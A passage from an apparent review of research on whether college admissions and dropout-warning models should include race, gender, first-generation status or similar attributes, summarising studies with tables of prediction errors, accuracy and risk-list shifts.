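Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues proved a more general version, which they call equity irrelevance, in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (2020). In their model, society gives each group a weight, ψ, and a planner with limited places admits the applicants with the highest expected outcome multiplied by ψ. If one group's ψ is raised, the planner admits more of its members, but no one's expected outcome changes.

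### The test on survey data

Kleinberg and colleagues tested their argument on data from the National Education Longitudinal Study of 1988, which followed a nationally representative sample of American eighth graders into adulthood. They simulated a college that admits half of its applicants and tries to avoid students whose college grade average would fall below 2.75.

According to Inside Higher Ed's summary, the aware procedure admitted a more racially diverse class than the blind one, and fewer of the students it admitted went on to earn low grades. The improvement came from differences in slope between Black and white students in how test scores and other predictors related to college grades. Because the blind model ignored these differences, it ranked Black applicants in the wrong order, as it did with Ben and Bea. A college that relied on it would reject some Black applicants who would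 do well and admit others who would struggle.

This simulation used students who had already been to college, most of them in the 1990s. It is good evidence that slopes can differ enough to matter, but a college would need to check its own records to find out whether they differ there today.

### When every group has the same cut-off

The theorem assumes that the planner may set a separate cut-off for each group. American colleges have not been able to do this by race in admissions since the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling. A college that cannot use separate cut-offs has to change how it ranks applicants if it wants a more diverse class.

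*The Academic Consequences of Affirmative Action Bans Combined with Diversity Targets* (Zitzewitz, 2025) examines a case of this kind. In 2006 the University of California, Los Angeles, which was under a state ban on affirmative action, faced protests over how few Black students it enrolled. It redesigned its admissions process, and the share of underrepresented minorities among admitted students rose by about 3 percentage points. But the main effect was to change which applicants were admitted within each racial group. In every group, admission rates fell for applicants with high SAT scores and low family income and parental education. Zitzewitz explains that a college that has a diversity target but cannot use race will favour applicants of every race whose applications resemble those of minority applicants. The equitable planner in the theorem would not have changed how applicants were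 ranked within each group.

Liang and colleagues found that a college may have good reason to withhold group identity when a vendor with different aims builds the model. *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* comes to the opposite conclusion for a regulator that can inspect the data, the training procedure and the decision rule. Such a regulator does best to allow any characteristic that helps prediction, because it can compare firms that face the same relationship between applicants' characteristics and their outcomes, and require a discriminating firm to make the same choices as the others. This result assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics have the same average outcome whatever their group, and that the regulator wants only to prevent discrimination. To rely on this result, a college would need similar access to its vendor's system.

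### Overprediction and underprediction

With a single cut-off, how adding the attribute affects a disadvantaged group depends on whether the blind model's predictions for that group are too high or too low. Researchers call such errors differential prediction, and in the United States they often go in the opposite direction from those in the coaching example. Predictions tend to be too high for Black and Hispanic students and too low for women, as they were in Sawyer's time.

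The largest recent source of figures is *Differential Validity and Prediction of the SAT* (Marini, Westrick and colleagues, 2019), a report for the College Board, which runs the SAT. It covers 223,858 students at 171 four-year colleges. The table gives the average gap between students' actual first-year grades and those predicted by a common equation. A minus sign means the prediction was too high.

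| Group | School grades only | SAT only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −0.18 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Hispanic | −0.10 | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| Asian | +0.08 | +0.02 | +0.03 |
| White | +0.05 | +0.04 | +0.03 |
| Women | +0.06 | +0.12 | +0.09 |
| Men | −0.08 | −0.16 | −0.11 |
| Parents without a high school diploma | −0.15 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Parents with a high school diploma only | −0.12 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
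| Parent with a graduate degree | +0.09 | +0.03 | +0.04 |

Fitted to these records, a model that includes the attributes would make lower predictions for Black students, Hispanic students and students whose parents did not go to college, and higher predictions for women, than a model that leaves them out. Fewer students from the first three groups would then be admitted under a common cut-off, but more of them would get calls from advisers.

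The corrections are small and matter mainly for students close to a cut-off. Marini and colleagues point out that when school grades and SAT scores are both predictors, the error for nearly every group is less than a fifth of a standard deviation, the usual threshold for a "small" effect. The table also shows that adding SAT scores to school grades makes some of the correction without the attribute, cutting the overprediction for Black students from 0.18 to 0.10.

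The report also has some evidence on slopes. Among white students, college grades correlated more strongly with school grades (0.57) than with SAT scores (0.50). Among Black students, the two correlations were the same (0.44), and among Asian students, the correlation with SAT scores was stronger (0.55 against 0.50). A correlation isn't a slope, because it also depends on how much the outcomes vary for other reasons, but this pattern is what one would expect if the best weights differed between groups.

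For an early warning system, the more relevant outcome is whether students come back for a second year. Here race added almost nothing once students had similar test scores. These are the return rates for students who scored between 1000 and 1190 on the SAT:

| Group | Returned for a second year |
|---|---|
| Black | 81% |
| Hispanic | 80% |
| White | 80% |
| Asian | 83% |
| Women | 82% |
| Men | 77% |
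| Parents without a high school diploma | 79% |
| Parents with a high school diploma only | 77% |
| Parent with a graduate degree | 83% |

So race might add little to a model that predicts dropout, even at colleges where a model that predicts grades needed it. Gender and parents' education would still improve the dropout predictions a little.

Newer studies do not all find the same errors. A 2025 paper by Friedman and colleagues studied "Ivy-Plus" colleges, which are the Ivy League and a few similarly selective universities. According to a summary by the Overdeck Family Foundation, students from different backgrounds with the same test scores did about equally well. At those colleges, adding a background attribute to a model that already uses test scores would do little to change its average prediction for each group.

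*Predicting College Freshman GPA* (Sanchez, 2025), a report for ACT, compared models with and without race for 4,711 students at ten public universities in one southern state. The models predicted whether a student would average a C or better in the first year. Sanchez concludes that leaving out race introduces no notable bias and may make the predictions fairer. But the standard for bias was loose. Sanchez accepted any ratio between two groups' rates from 0.8 to 1.25, so a model that recognised 95% of the successful students in one group and 77% in the other would have passed. Only 618 of the students were Black, and Sanchez set aside 30% of the full sample for testing, so the models were tested on perhaps 185 Black students.

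Judging by the studies on its *SAT Validity* page, the College Board has not published anything on differential prediction since its 2019 report. A pilot study of the newer digital SAT found that its results held for the student subgroups it examined.

### Where the errors come from

Marini and colleagues list several possible causes of differential prediction and say they are hard to separate. Students' earlier schooling or home life may matter in ways that test scores and grades don't capture. Some groups may have a harder time settling in at college, or take courses with stricter marking. Part of the difference may also be due more to high schools than to race. If everyone from a poorly funded school tends to do worse than predicted, a model that includes race but no information about schools will attribute the difference to race.

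Another candidate is the admissions process. Colleges see grades only for the students they enrol, so a model learns only from people whom admissions officers selected. *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) explains how this kind of selection can reverse a bias. If judges are reluctant to release Black defendants before trial, the few they release will be unusually low-risk. An algorithm trained on released defendants will then rate Black defendants as safer than white defendants with similar records. The more the judges discriminated against Black defendants, the more the algorithm will favour them. This happens only if the judges acted on information that is missing from the data.

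The same could happen in admissions. If officers held group B to a higher standard at interview and nobody recorded the scores, the B students who enrolled would do better than expected from their files, and an aware model would raise its predictions for every B applicant. If the standard were lower, they would do worse than expected, and the model would lower its predictions. Marini and colleagues list affirmative action among the proposed causes of overprediction. If affirmative action explains part of the gap, a correction based on classes admitted before 2023 will be too large for later ones.

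This is less of a problem for a dropout model, because the college knows whether each enrolled student came back. But the model still learns only about the kinds of students the college has admitted.

### When the recorded outcome is biased

The theorem also assumes that the outcome ranks students correctly within each group. Recorded outcomes often differ from what a college cares about. For example, a grade is a proxy for learning, and a missing enrolment record is a proxy for dropping out, although some students without a record may have transferred to another university.

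Rambachan and colleagues split the gap between two groups' average predictions into three parts:

gap in predictions = gap in true outcomes + gap in measurement error + gap in estimation error

Suppose a model predicts that 30% of first-generation students and 20% of other students will fail a course. Of the 10-point gap, 4 points might reflect real differences in learning, 5 might come from harsher marking, and 1 might arise because the model had too few first-generation students to learn from. Better data could remove the 6 points due to marking and the small sample, but the other 4 would remain until the college or someone else changed the students' circumstances.

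*An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* argues that equity irrelevance still holds when the recorded outcome is biased against a group, as long as the data contain some useful signal. But the planner in that model already has beliefs about how the recorded outcome relates to the true one. A college usually doesn't know this relationship and can't learn it from grades alone.

If the bias is the same for everyone in a group, a college that knows its size can in principle correct it easily. Suppose instructors mark every student in group B 0.2 grade points too low. The aware model still ranks group B students in the right order, so the college can correct the error by lowering their cut-off by 0.2.

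Bias that affects only part of a group does more damage. Suppose instructors mark B students 0.3 too low in laboratory courses, where they know who wrote each report, but mark everyone fairly in anonymous exams. Two B students, Bea and Ben, deserve 3.1 and 2.9. Bea takes laboratory courses and Ben takes exam courses. An aware model that can fit a separate slope for each group learns that B students get lower grades in laboratory courses. It predicts 2.8 for Bea and 2.9 for Ben, which puts them in the wrong order, and no group cut-off can fix that. If B students make up a fifth of those in laboratory courses, a blind model spreads the penalty over everyone in those courses and lowers each prediction by only 0.06. It predicts 3.04 for Bea, which keeps her ahead of Ben.

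Fitting a separate slope for each group is therefore useful when the slopes are real but harmful when they come from biased records. The aware model will match the recorded outcomes more closely in both cases, so a college can't distinguish between them by testing accuracy against those records. The college needs outside evidence, such as a comparison of anonymous and named marking.

The difficulty is greatest when the recorded outcome is somebody's earlier decision. Lee, Harvey and colleagues (2024), in *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit*, studied a model of this kind at an engineering-focused American university that admits about 5% of applicants. The university uses a model to decide which applications its staff should read first. Lee and colleagues trained their version on 44,293 applications from three years to predict whether admissions officers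 would admit each applicant. They then ranked the following year's 15,540 applicants and treated the top fifth as the priority pool. To see what each kind of information contributed, they removed some inputs and refitted the model.

| Inputs | Underrepresented minorities in the pool | First-generation students in the pool | Average test percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53% | 27% | 97.0 |
| Without race | 20% | 26% | 97.8 |
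| Without race, sex, family background and similar inputs | 15% | 11% | about the same as without race |

Underrepresented minorities made up 16% of all applicants. Removing race from the model cut their share of the priority pool by more than half and raised the pool's average test score by the equivalent of about 10 SAT points. The share of the pool that the university had admitted or waitlisted rose from 47% to 49%. Lee and colleagues conclude that leaving out race makes the pool less diverse without meaningfully improving its academic merit.

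The large effect of race in this model reflects the officers' earlier admissions decisions. They had sought a diverse class, and 51% of the students they admitted belonged to underrepresented minorities. The model learned this preference as a higher baseline chance of admission for those applicants. The study has no data on college grades, so it doesn't test whether race helps predict who will do well in college. In a dropout model, the weight on race would depend on which students dropped out, and it could be much smaller or have the opposite sign.

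Lee and colleagues also measured how much an applicant's place in the priority pool depended on chance, by refitting each model 1,000 times to random resamples of the same training data. With race included, 9% of applicants landed in the pool almost every time, 60% almost never did, and the result for the other 31% varied between resamples. Without race, the result varied for 42%. One likely reason is that race had separated many applicants whose files otherwise looked alike, so removing it left more of them close to the cut-off.

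### Why simple models make group membership useful

Group membership can improve a model's predictions even when it would not improve predictions based on a student's full record. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2019) show in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that this happens whenever someone simplifies a model in certain common ways, such as by dropping inputs or using a short decision tree.

In their set-up, an applicant's true merit depends only on her characteristics, not on her group. One group is disadvantaged, meaning that fewer of its members have the characteristics that go with high merit. A simplified model sorts applicants into cells and gives everyone in a cell the cell's average merit, ignoring the remaining differences between them.

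Their example is a college that stops reading admissions essays. Suppose a strong essay predicts 0.4 extra grade points, and that 60% of the advantaged group and 30% of the disadvantaged group write one. While the college reads the essays, it gains nothing by knowing an applicant's group. Once it stops, two applicants with the same test scores and school grades look identical to it. If the groups are the same size, the simplified model adds the average value of an essay, 0.18 points, to both applicants' predicted grades.

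A college that wants more accurate predictions now has a reason to look at group membership. It can credit advantaged applicants with 0.24 points and disadvantaged applicants with 0.12, which is more accurate on average. But a disadvantaged applicant who wrote an excellent essay can't show it to the college, and the college also marks her down because other people in her group tend to write weaker ones.

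Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that the incentive appears with every simplification of this kind that averages together applicants of different merit. They also prove that a more complex model always exists that is more accurate and better for the disadvantaged group. In the example, the college could read only the disadvantaged applicants' essays and move the applicants with strong essays up the list. The class would then have higher average merit and more disadvantaged students.

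They see a parallel in research by Agan and Starr on "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. After these laws took effect, the racial gap in employer callbacks grew. One explanation is that employers who could no longer see applicants' records used race to guess who had one.

The proofs assume that group membership has no effect on merit once all the relevant characteristics are known. The survey data that Kleinberg and colleagues used did not fit this assumption, since the same test score meant different things for Black and white students. But a survey that recorded more about the students might have explained some of the difference. For instance, if the data included students' access to coaching, the model in the first example of this section would not need group membership as a predictor.

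The argument applies to early warning systems. Many schools like simple ones, such as the Chicago model, because staff can understand them. Adding race or family income will probably improve such a system, because the system uses so little other information. Recording the hours a student works, or whether she has an unpaid tuition bill, could improve it as much and would also distinguish her from other students in her racial or income group.

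## Student outcome models built both with and without the attribute

How much an attribute affects a model's predictions depends on what other data the college has. The surest way to measure the effect is to fit the same model with and without the attribute, then score the same students with both versions. Researchers have done this for leaving college, failing a course, completing a degree and dropping out of high school. In most of these comparisons overall accuracy hardly changed, but the ranking of students by risk sometimes changed.

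### A large university with and without four attributes

Yu and colleagues built aware and blind models that differed only in four attributes: gender, first-generation status, minority status and high financial need. They fitted them separately for online and residential students, using logistic regression and also gradient boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors left by earlier ones. Both versions then scored the 6,939 online and 14,275 residential students who entered in fall 2018. These are the results for the boosted trees:

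| | Online, aware | Online, blind | Residential, aware | Residential, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.8% | 75.6% | 83.9% | 83.9% |
| Miss rate | 32.7% | 32.9% | 45.9% | 45.9% |
| False alarm rate | 17.6% | 17.7% | 10.9% | 10.9% |

The largest difference in accuracy, 0.2 points, amounts to about 14 online students. With logistic regression, the blind model was more accurate by the same margin. None of these differences was statistically significant. The test was not very sensitive, because it treated the two sets of results as if they came from different students, but the differences would be small even if a more sensitive test found them significant.

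The models made mistakes at different rates for different groups. Among residential students, error rates differed by all four attributes, especially the miss rate, but the gaps were about the same size whether or not the model included the attributes. Both versions missed 46% of the residential students who left. Flagging nobody would have been right 83.1% of the time, and both versions were less than a percentage point more accurate than that. The records lacked most of the information needed to identify those students, and the four attributes did not supply it.

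Yu and colleagues tested two explanations for the small effect. One was that the attributes had little to do with dropping out. To check this, they predicted dropout from the four attributes alone, in every combination, and measured the fit with an adjusted version of McFadden's R²:

adjusted R² = 1 − (log L(model) − k) / log L(base)

L(model) is the probability that the fitted model assigns to the outcomes that occurred. L(base) is the same probability for a model that gives every student the same risk, and k is a penalty for the number of weights. A score of 0 means that the attributes do not improve the predictions. The score was 0.006 for both online and residential students. Among residential students, 17.9% of first-generation students left, compared with 13.5% of others, but a difference of that size is of very little help in predicting whether any one student will leave.

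The other explanation was that the remaining features already contained the attributes. To test this, Yu and colleagues used the blind model's 54 features to predict each attribute. Gender scored 0.159 for online students and 0.187 for residential students, perhaps because men and women tend to choose different majors. The researchers judged that the features did not noticeably encode the other three attributes. So at this university, deleting first-generation status removed information that the model could not recover from proxies, but accuracy stayed the same because that information was of little use.

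Deho, Joksimovic and colleagues (2023) got a similar result in *Should Learning Analytics Models Include Sensitive Attributes?*, using three years of dropout data for one programme at a large Australian university. Including the protected attributes made only a marginal difference to accuracy and fairness. They concluded that the effect depends on how closely an attribute is related to the outcome, so a college with larger differences between groups could get a different result.

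### Moving down the risk list

Yu and colleagues also ranked the 2018 class by each model's predicted risk and recorded how many places adding the attributes moved each student. Moving up means a higher predicted risk. In each row of the table, the group with more dropouts comes first.

| Students | Groups compared | Dropout rates | Average move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online | Men / women | 49.5% / 40.7% | 88 down / 51 up |
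| Online | Minority / Asian and white | 46.6% / 42.4% | almost none |
| Online | High need / lower need | 45.8% / 40.5% | 60 down / 105 up |
| Online | Not first-generation / first-generation | 44.1% / 43.7% | 14 down / 19 up |
| Residential | Men / women | 15.6% / 14.0% | 15 down / 16 up |
| Residential | Minority / Asian and white | 16.8% / 13.7% | 23 down / 13 up |
| Residential | First-generation / not first-generation | 17.9% / 13.5% | 62 down / 27 up |
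| Residential | High need / lower need | 17.0% / 12.8% | 7 down / 7 up |

The group with more dropouts always moved down, except in the online minority comparison, where the difference was negligible. The moves are small for lists this long, so they would change the outcome only for students already close to the cut-off. Yu and colleagues write that the moves were larger where the gaps in dropout rates were larger, but groups with similar gaps could move very different distances. High-need residential students had a gap of 4.2 points and moved 7 places, while first-generation residential students had a gap of 4.4 points and moved 62. The aware model received all four attributes at once, so none of these figures isolates the effect of one attribute.

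Yu and colleagues consider this change fairer because it narrows the gaps in predicted risk between groups. That makes sense in admissions, but in an early warning system, students ranked as lower risk are less likely to get a call from an adviser. By that standard, adding the attributes left first-generation residential students slightly worse off, and they had the highest dropout rate of any residential group in the table.

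It may seem odd that a model can learn that more first-generation students leave and then lower their predicted risk. This can happen because the model compares students with the same grades. Suppose a college has 100 first-generation students and 100 others, and knows whether each had low or high grades in the first term:

| First-term grades | First-generation students | Other students | Blind prediction |
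|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50, of whom 36% leave | 20, of whom 40% leave | 37% |
| High | 50, of whom 8% leave | 80, of whom 10% leave | 9% |
| All | 100, of whom 22% leave | 100, of whom 16% leave | |

First-generation students leave more often overall because more of them have low grades. But among students with the same grades, first-generation students leave slightly less often than others. The blind model already predicts higher risk for everyone with low grades, so adding first-generation status in the aware model lowers first-generation students' risk scores by about a point and raises other students' scores.

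Suppose the advising office can call 20 students. The blind model gives the 70 students with low grades the same score, so if the office picks among them at random, about 14 of its calls go to first-generation students. With the aware model, all 20 calls go to low-grade students who are not first-generation. Those calls reach 8 students who would have left, compared with an average of between 7 and 8 under the blind model. Real scores have fewer ties, so the shift would be smaller, but the example shows that an attribute can change who gets help while barely improving accuracy.

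Students with the same grades might differ in this way for several reasons. Those who earned the grades with less money and less family experience of college may be unusually persistent. Some of the better-off students counted as dropouts may also have transferred to another university, in which case the aware model might have moved students up the list because they had good alternatives. Accuracy did not change, so there is little sign that the new order was better.

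### The same accuracy, but a different list

In Virginia's community colleges, adding race to a model had the opposite effect on the ranking. In *Are Algorithms Biased in Education?*, Bird, Castleman and Song (2023) fitted two logistic regressions to the colleges' records. The first used 287 inputs to predict whether a student would get at least a C in a course, and they tested it on 754,209 course enrolments from 2019. The second used 294 inputs to predict whether a student would complete a degree or certificate within six years, and they tested it on 62,618 students. Race was the only attribute they added or removed, and the degree model always included gender and parents' education.

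Including race had almost no effect on how well the models distinguished successful students from unsuccessful ones. In the course model, the AUC was about 80% for white students and 78% for Black students, with or without race. In the degree model, it was 89% and 88%.

But the blind course model overestimated Black students' chances of passing. Among students with the lowest 30% of scores, 53.8% of white students passed their course, compared with 47.2% of Black students. Some Black students would therefore have missed out on help that went to white students who were less likely to fail.

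Bird and colleagues ran a simulation to measure the size of this problem. They first flagged every student who scored below a cut-off. If the flagged Black students had a lower success rate than the flagged white students, the researchers flagged the lowest-scoring Black student above the cut-off and unflagged the highest-scoring white student below it. They repeated this swap until the two success rates were equal. When the cut-off flagged the lowest tenth of scores, the swaps raised the share of Black students who were flagged from 14.1% to 17.3%.

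When Bird and colleagues added race to the course model, its weight was −0.3 on the log-odds scale. A Black student whose other inputs implied a 50% chance of passing now had a predicted chance of about 43%. The model flagged more Black students, and the shortfall measured in the simulation shrank, most among students with the lowest scores. AUC did not reflect the improvement because it compares every successful student with every unsuccessful one, and most of those pairs have scores too far apart for a small correction to reverse their order.

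In the degree model, the weight on race was −0.03, too small to distinguish from zero, and adding race slightly increased the measured shortfall. Using separate models for Black and white students increased it much more. Bird and colleagues explain that each separate model put exactly a tenth of its own group in the lowest tenth of scores, whereas the combined model put far more than a tenth of Black students there. Because 22.4% of Black students completed a degree, compared with 39.2% of white students, flagging equal shares of both groups left out many Black students who needed help.

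The simulation can also show a shortfall when every score is correct. Suppose all the flagged students have either a 10% or a 30% chance of success, and the model predicts these chances perfectly for both groups. If half of the flagged Black students and a quarter of the flagged white students are at 10%, the groups' average success rates are 20% and 25%. The simulation would keep swapping students even though the predictions were correct. This may account for some of the shortfall in the degree model, where race had almost no weight once the model included the other predictors. It is less of a concern for the course model, because Black students passed less often than white students with similar scores.

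Although the blind course model understated Black students' risk, it missed a smaller share of the Black students who went on to struggle (40%) than of the white students who did (48%), with the cut-off set at the average pass rate. It flagged Black students more often because more of them had low scores. A college looking only at these group-wide miss rates would conclude that the model served Black students better. Bird and colleagues put more weight on the comparison at the cut-off, because that is where a college decides who gets the last available appointment.

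Adding race had opposite effects in Virginia and at the university Yu and colleagues studied, perhaps because the models predicted different outcomes. The Virginia course model predicted grades, which race-blind equations in admissions research also tend to overpredict for Black students. Yu and colleagues predicted whether students would return, and they already had first-term grades.

Bird and colleagues looked for the cause of the shortfall. Separate models for the most popular courses did not consistently reduce it, and neither did training on equal numbers of Black and non-Black students. The shortfall was more than twice as large for first-term students, for whom the colleges had no earlier grades or credits, as for returning students. Black students were also more likely to be in their first term. Bird and colleagues suggest adding data from high school transcripts or a survey of new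 students.

### High school dropout at different cut-offs

A college can move its cut-off at any time, and an attribute that makes no difference at one cut-off may matter at another. Pan and Zhang tested this in *Examining the Algorithmic Fairness in Predicting High School Dropouts* (2024), using a national survey of American students who were in ninth grade in 2009. They used information from the first term of that year to predict which of 17,332 students would ever drop out of high school, and 2,714 did. The inputs included a maths test, family socioeconomic status, interest in school and how much education students and parents expected the student to complete. Pan and Zhang fitted five kinds of model with gender and race, and again without either.

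| Method | AUC, aware | AUC, blind | Miss rate, aware | Miss rate, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 71.3% | 74.4% | 51.0% | 39.6% |
| Random forest | 76.4% | 76.5% | 62.6% | 59.9% |
| Boosted trees | 75.8% | 75.2% | 51.4% | 52.1% |
| Support vector machine | 78.8% | 78.9% | 28.9% | 28.4% |
| Neural network | 78.6% | 78.7% | 27.6% | 26.3% |

The miss rates are for a cut-off of 0.5. For four of the methods, the choice of method mattered far more than whether the model included the attributes, but removing gender and race cut the miss rate of logistic regression by 11 points.

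That result is hard to explain, since two unhelpful inputs usually have little effect on a regression fitted to thousands of students. It may have come from the way Pan and Zhang prepared the data. Before fitting the regression, they made up for the small number of dropouts by creating artificial ones, each a blend of similar real students. A blend of a Black student and a white student has a value for race that no real student has, and this could have distorted the regression's coefficients. For the neural network and the support vector machine, they gave real dropouts extra weight instead of creating artificial ones, and neither model changed much.

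Pan and Zhang then checked fairness at cut-offs from 0.25 to 0.90 for the regression and the neural network. They asked whether the model flagged two groups equally often once it compared students with similar socioeconomic status, engagement with school and eighth-grade maths. For the neural network, they found significant differences at these cut-offs:

| Groups compared | With gender and race | Without gender and race |
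|---|---|---|
| Women and men | none | about 0.48 to 0.63 |
| Black and white students | below about 0.51 | almost none |
| Asian and white students | 0.35 to 0.80 | almost none |

Removing both attributes almost eliminated the racial differences but introduced one between women and men. The regression that included the attributes treated the groups differently at every cut-off in all three comparisons, while the regression without them had almost no racial differences. Pan and Zhang recommend that developers publish the range of cut-offs at which a model shows no bias.

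Their test favours blind models, though, because a model counts as fair if it flags students with similar records equally often regardless of race. If Black students drop out more than white students with similar family backgrounds and maths results, an aware model that predicted this correctly would fail the test, while a blind model that did not predict it could pass. The "safe" range also depends on sample size. They tested the models on about 3,500 students, and at a high cut-off a model flags so few of them that the test could miss a real difference.

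### Race compared with other modelling choices

*Understanding Predictive Models of Student Success with a Multiverse Analysis* (Tang, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) compared the decision to include race with ten other modeling decisions. In a multiverse analysis, researchers run every combination of a set of reasonable choices to see which ones affect the result. These models used about 100,000 records from a public research university in the United States to predict whether first-year students would return the following fall. The other decisions included whether to use sex, transfer students and the Covid period, how to handle missing values, and which algorithm to use. The combinations produced 6,912 models.

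Tang and colleagues ranked all the models that included race by AUC, did the same for those that left it out, and plotted the two curves together. The curves overlapped almost completely. Including race also made almost no difference to the gap in error rates between men and women. The gap between racial groups, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.1 smaller without race in some models and no different in the rest.

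Other modeling choices had much larger effects than including race. Because about 98% of students returned, Tang and colleagues tried two ways of balancing the data before fitting a model. Adding artificial leavers raised AUC slightly, while removing most of the returning students lowered it by 20 to 25 points. Models fitted to the reduced data also had racial gaps 0.3 to 0.6 smaller, but Tang and colleagues think this was because those models predicted badly for every race. Even how they handled missing values mattered more than race. Models did better when incomplete records were dropped than when blanks were filled in with the most common value.

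The evidence that leaving out race made the models slightly fairer is weak. With 98% of students returning, a test set of 20,000 to 30,000 records would contain only about 400 to 600 students who left, divided among several racial groups. A few students in the smallest group could change the gap considerably. Tang and colleagues also sorted each curve separately, so the plots compare two collections of models and do not show how often adding race to a particular model made it better or worse, or which students' predictions it changed.

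### Models that always included demographics

Two other studies that often come up in this debate measured how models that included demographic information performed for different groups, but neither compared models built with and without the attribute.

Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2023), in *Inside the Black Box*, used a national survey of 15,244 American students who were in tenth grade in 2002. For those who went to a four-year college, they predicted who would earn a bachelor's degree within eight years of finishing high school. They used 27 common predictors and four algorithms, which were about 77% accurate on average. The results for one of them, a random forest, differed widely between groups:

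| Group | Graduates wrongly predicted not to graduate | Non-graduates wrongly predicted to graduate |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 19% | 33% |
| Hispanic | 21% | 28% |
| White | 12% | 65% |
| Asian | 6% | 73% |

In an early warning system, the first column is the false alarm rate and the second is the miss rate. The model would have flagged more Black and Hispanic students who were going to succeed, and missed most of the white and Asian students who were not. In admissions, the same errors would lead colleges to reject Black and Hispanic applicants who would have succeeded. Gándara and colleagues point out that in advising, those students could receive more support as a result of the errors.

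The study cannot show that the demographic inputs are responsible for these gaps. A model without them would still have had inputs such as school grades and family circumstances. About 56% of the Black students in the data and 72% of the white students earned a degree, and when base rates differ this much, gaps in the error rates are hard to avoid. Gándara and colleagues leave the choice of variables for future work, but they mention a 2021 study of Virginia's community colleges by Bird and others, in which leaving out sensitive attributes changed accuracy by less than 1%.

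Gándara and colleagues also tried four standard techniques for reducing the gaps. Giving more weight to successful students from disadvantaged groups had little effect. The most effective technique, which refitted the model repeatedly under a fairness constraint, narrowed the gaps for Black and Hispanic students on all four of the study's measures. None of the techniques closed the gaps completely. Most reduced accuracy by only 1 or 2 points, but one increased it by 10 to 17 points, which is surprising because an added constraint normally makes a model less accurate.

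In *Examining Algorithmic Fairness for First-Term College Grade Prediction Models*, Yanagiura, Yano and colleagues predicted which first-year students would have a first-term average below 2.0, from information available before they had any college grades. Of the 2,457 students they studied at a private university in Japan, 19.1% fell below 2.0. The university did not record race, family income or first-generation status, so Yanagiura and colleagues defined an at-risk group as students with at least two of four characteristics: being male, enrolling in a particular department, entering through athletic or cultural admissions, and coming from a low-ranked high school. In this group, 41.6% had low grades, compared with 15.9% of other students.

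Two of the three algorithms still predicted less well for at-risk students, even though the models included all four characteristics. With logistic regression, for example, the AUC was 71% for at-risk students and 75% for the rest. The random forest predicted better for at-risk students than for the rest, but its predicted risks matched the actual rates poorly. Adding scores from a test of 33 non-academic skills, such as planning and teamwork, improved the predictions slightly but didn't narrow the gap.

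The more troubling errors concerned at-risk students with low predicted risk. More of them got poor grades than either the logistic regression or the boosted trees predicted, so a college could have overlooked some of these students. This happened even though both models included whether a student was male or had come from a low-ranked school. A model that includes a group attribute can therefore still be wrong about the group, for instance if it captures a difference in overall risk but misses a difference in how other predictors relate to risk.

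### The comparisons side by side

| Study | Students | Outcome | Method | Attributes varied | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 93,457 residential and 24,198 online, US | Leaving within a year | Logistic regression, boosted trees | Gender, minority status, first-generation status, financial need | Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points; most higher-dropout groups moved slightly down the risk list |
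| Deho and colleagues | One Australian programme over three years | Dropping out | Machine learning | Protected attributes | Marginal effect on accuracy and fairness |
| Bird and colleagues, courses | 5.2 million course enrolments, US | Grade of C or better | Logistic regression | Race | AUC unchanged; including race flagged more struggling Black students |
| Bird and colleagues, degrees | 385,800, US | Degree or certificate within six years | Logistic regression | Race | AUC unchanged; including race slightly increased the measured shortfall |
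| Pan and Zhang | 17,332, US | Ever dropping out of high school | Five algorithms | Gender and race | Little change in accuracy except in logistic regression, which missed fewer dropouts without them; fairness depended on the cut-off |
| Tang and colleagues | About 100,000 records, US | Returning for a second year | Three algorithms, 6,912 versions | Race and sex | AUC the same with or without race; racial gap slightly smaller without race in some versions |
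| Gándara and colleagues | Survey of 15,244, US | Bachelor's degree | Four algorithms | None | Large gaps in error rates between racial groups |
| Yanagiura and colleagues | 2,457, Japan | First-term average below 2.0 | Three algorithms | None | Lower AUC for at-risk students in two of three algorithms |

### When the attribute should matter more

An attribute changes a prediction only as far as it adds information that the other inputs lack. In most of the comparisons above, the other inputs included college grades or dozens of details about the student. The attribute should matter more before those records exist, and the earlier example with first-generation students shows why.

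Suppose the college runs its model in September, before first-term grades are available, and knows only which students are first-generation. The model with the attribute predicts a risk of 22% for first-generation students and 16% for the others, so first-generation students go to the top of the call list. In January the college reruns the model with grades added. First-generation status now lowers a student's predicted risk, because the grades account for slightly more than the whole gap. Including the attribute makes first-generation students more likely to get a call in September and less likely to get one in January, even though their chances haven't changed.

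The results from Virginia fit the first half of this example, since the blind models missed more Black students in their first term than later. At the Japanese university, where 28.3% of men and 10.3% of women had low grades, gender was among the most influential inputs in the boosted trees, behind high school grades and the English test. But Yanagiura and colleagues did not refit the model without gender. If they had, high school grades and test scores might have made up for some of its absence.

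Including the attribute does not always improve predictions made before enrolment. Race improved the ranking of applicants in the admissions data that Kleinberg and colleagues used, but it made predictions of freshman grades worse at many of the colleges Sawyer studied. Even a model with few features may change little when the attribute is added, because the content of the other features matters more than their number. Tang and colleagues used only 17 features, but one was the student's college grade average, which may have already provided most of the predictive information that race could add.

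The attribute should also add more to a model when the gaps between groups are larger. Yu and colleagues suggest that it might have mattered more at a university with greater inequalities than the one they studied, where dropout rates for residential students differed by less than 5 points on every attribute. But even when the gap is large, the attribute adds little if the other inputs explain the gap. Degree completion in Virginia differed by almost 17 points between Black and white students, but race had almost no weight in the degree model.

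A college that has its own model can compare the two versions by fitting both to earlier classes, scoring a later class whose outcomes it already knows, and listing the students whom only one version flags. If the list is short, the choice will affect few students. Otherwise, the college can check which groups are flagged more or less often and which version found more of the students who left. A college that buys its model can ask the vendor for both sets of scores and make the same comparison with its own records.

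## From score to list of flagged students: Wisconsin's dropout warning system

Comparing a blind and an aware model shows which students only one of them flags, but a school still has to judge whether either list is fair. Two tests of fairness are calibration within groups and equal false alarm rates across groups. Analysts found that Wisconsin's dropout warning system had a problem on each test, and an obvious fix for either problem would have made the other worse.

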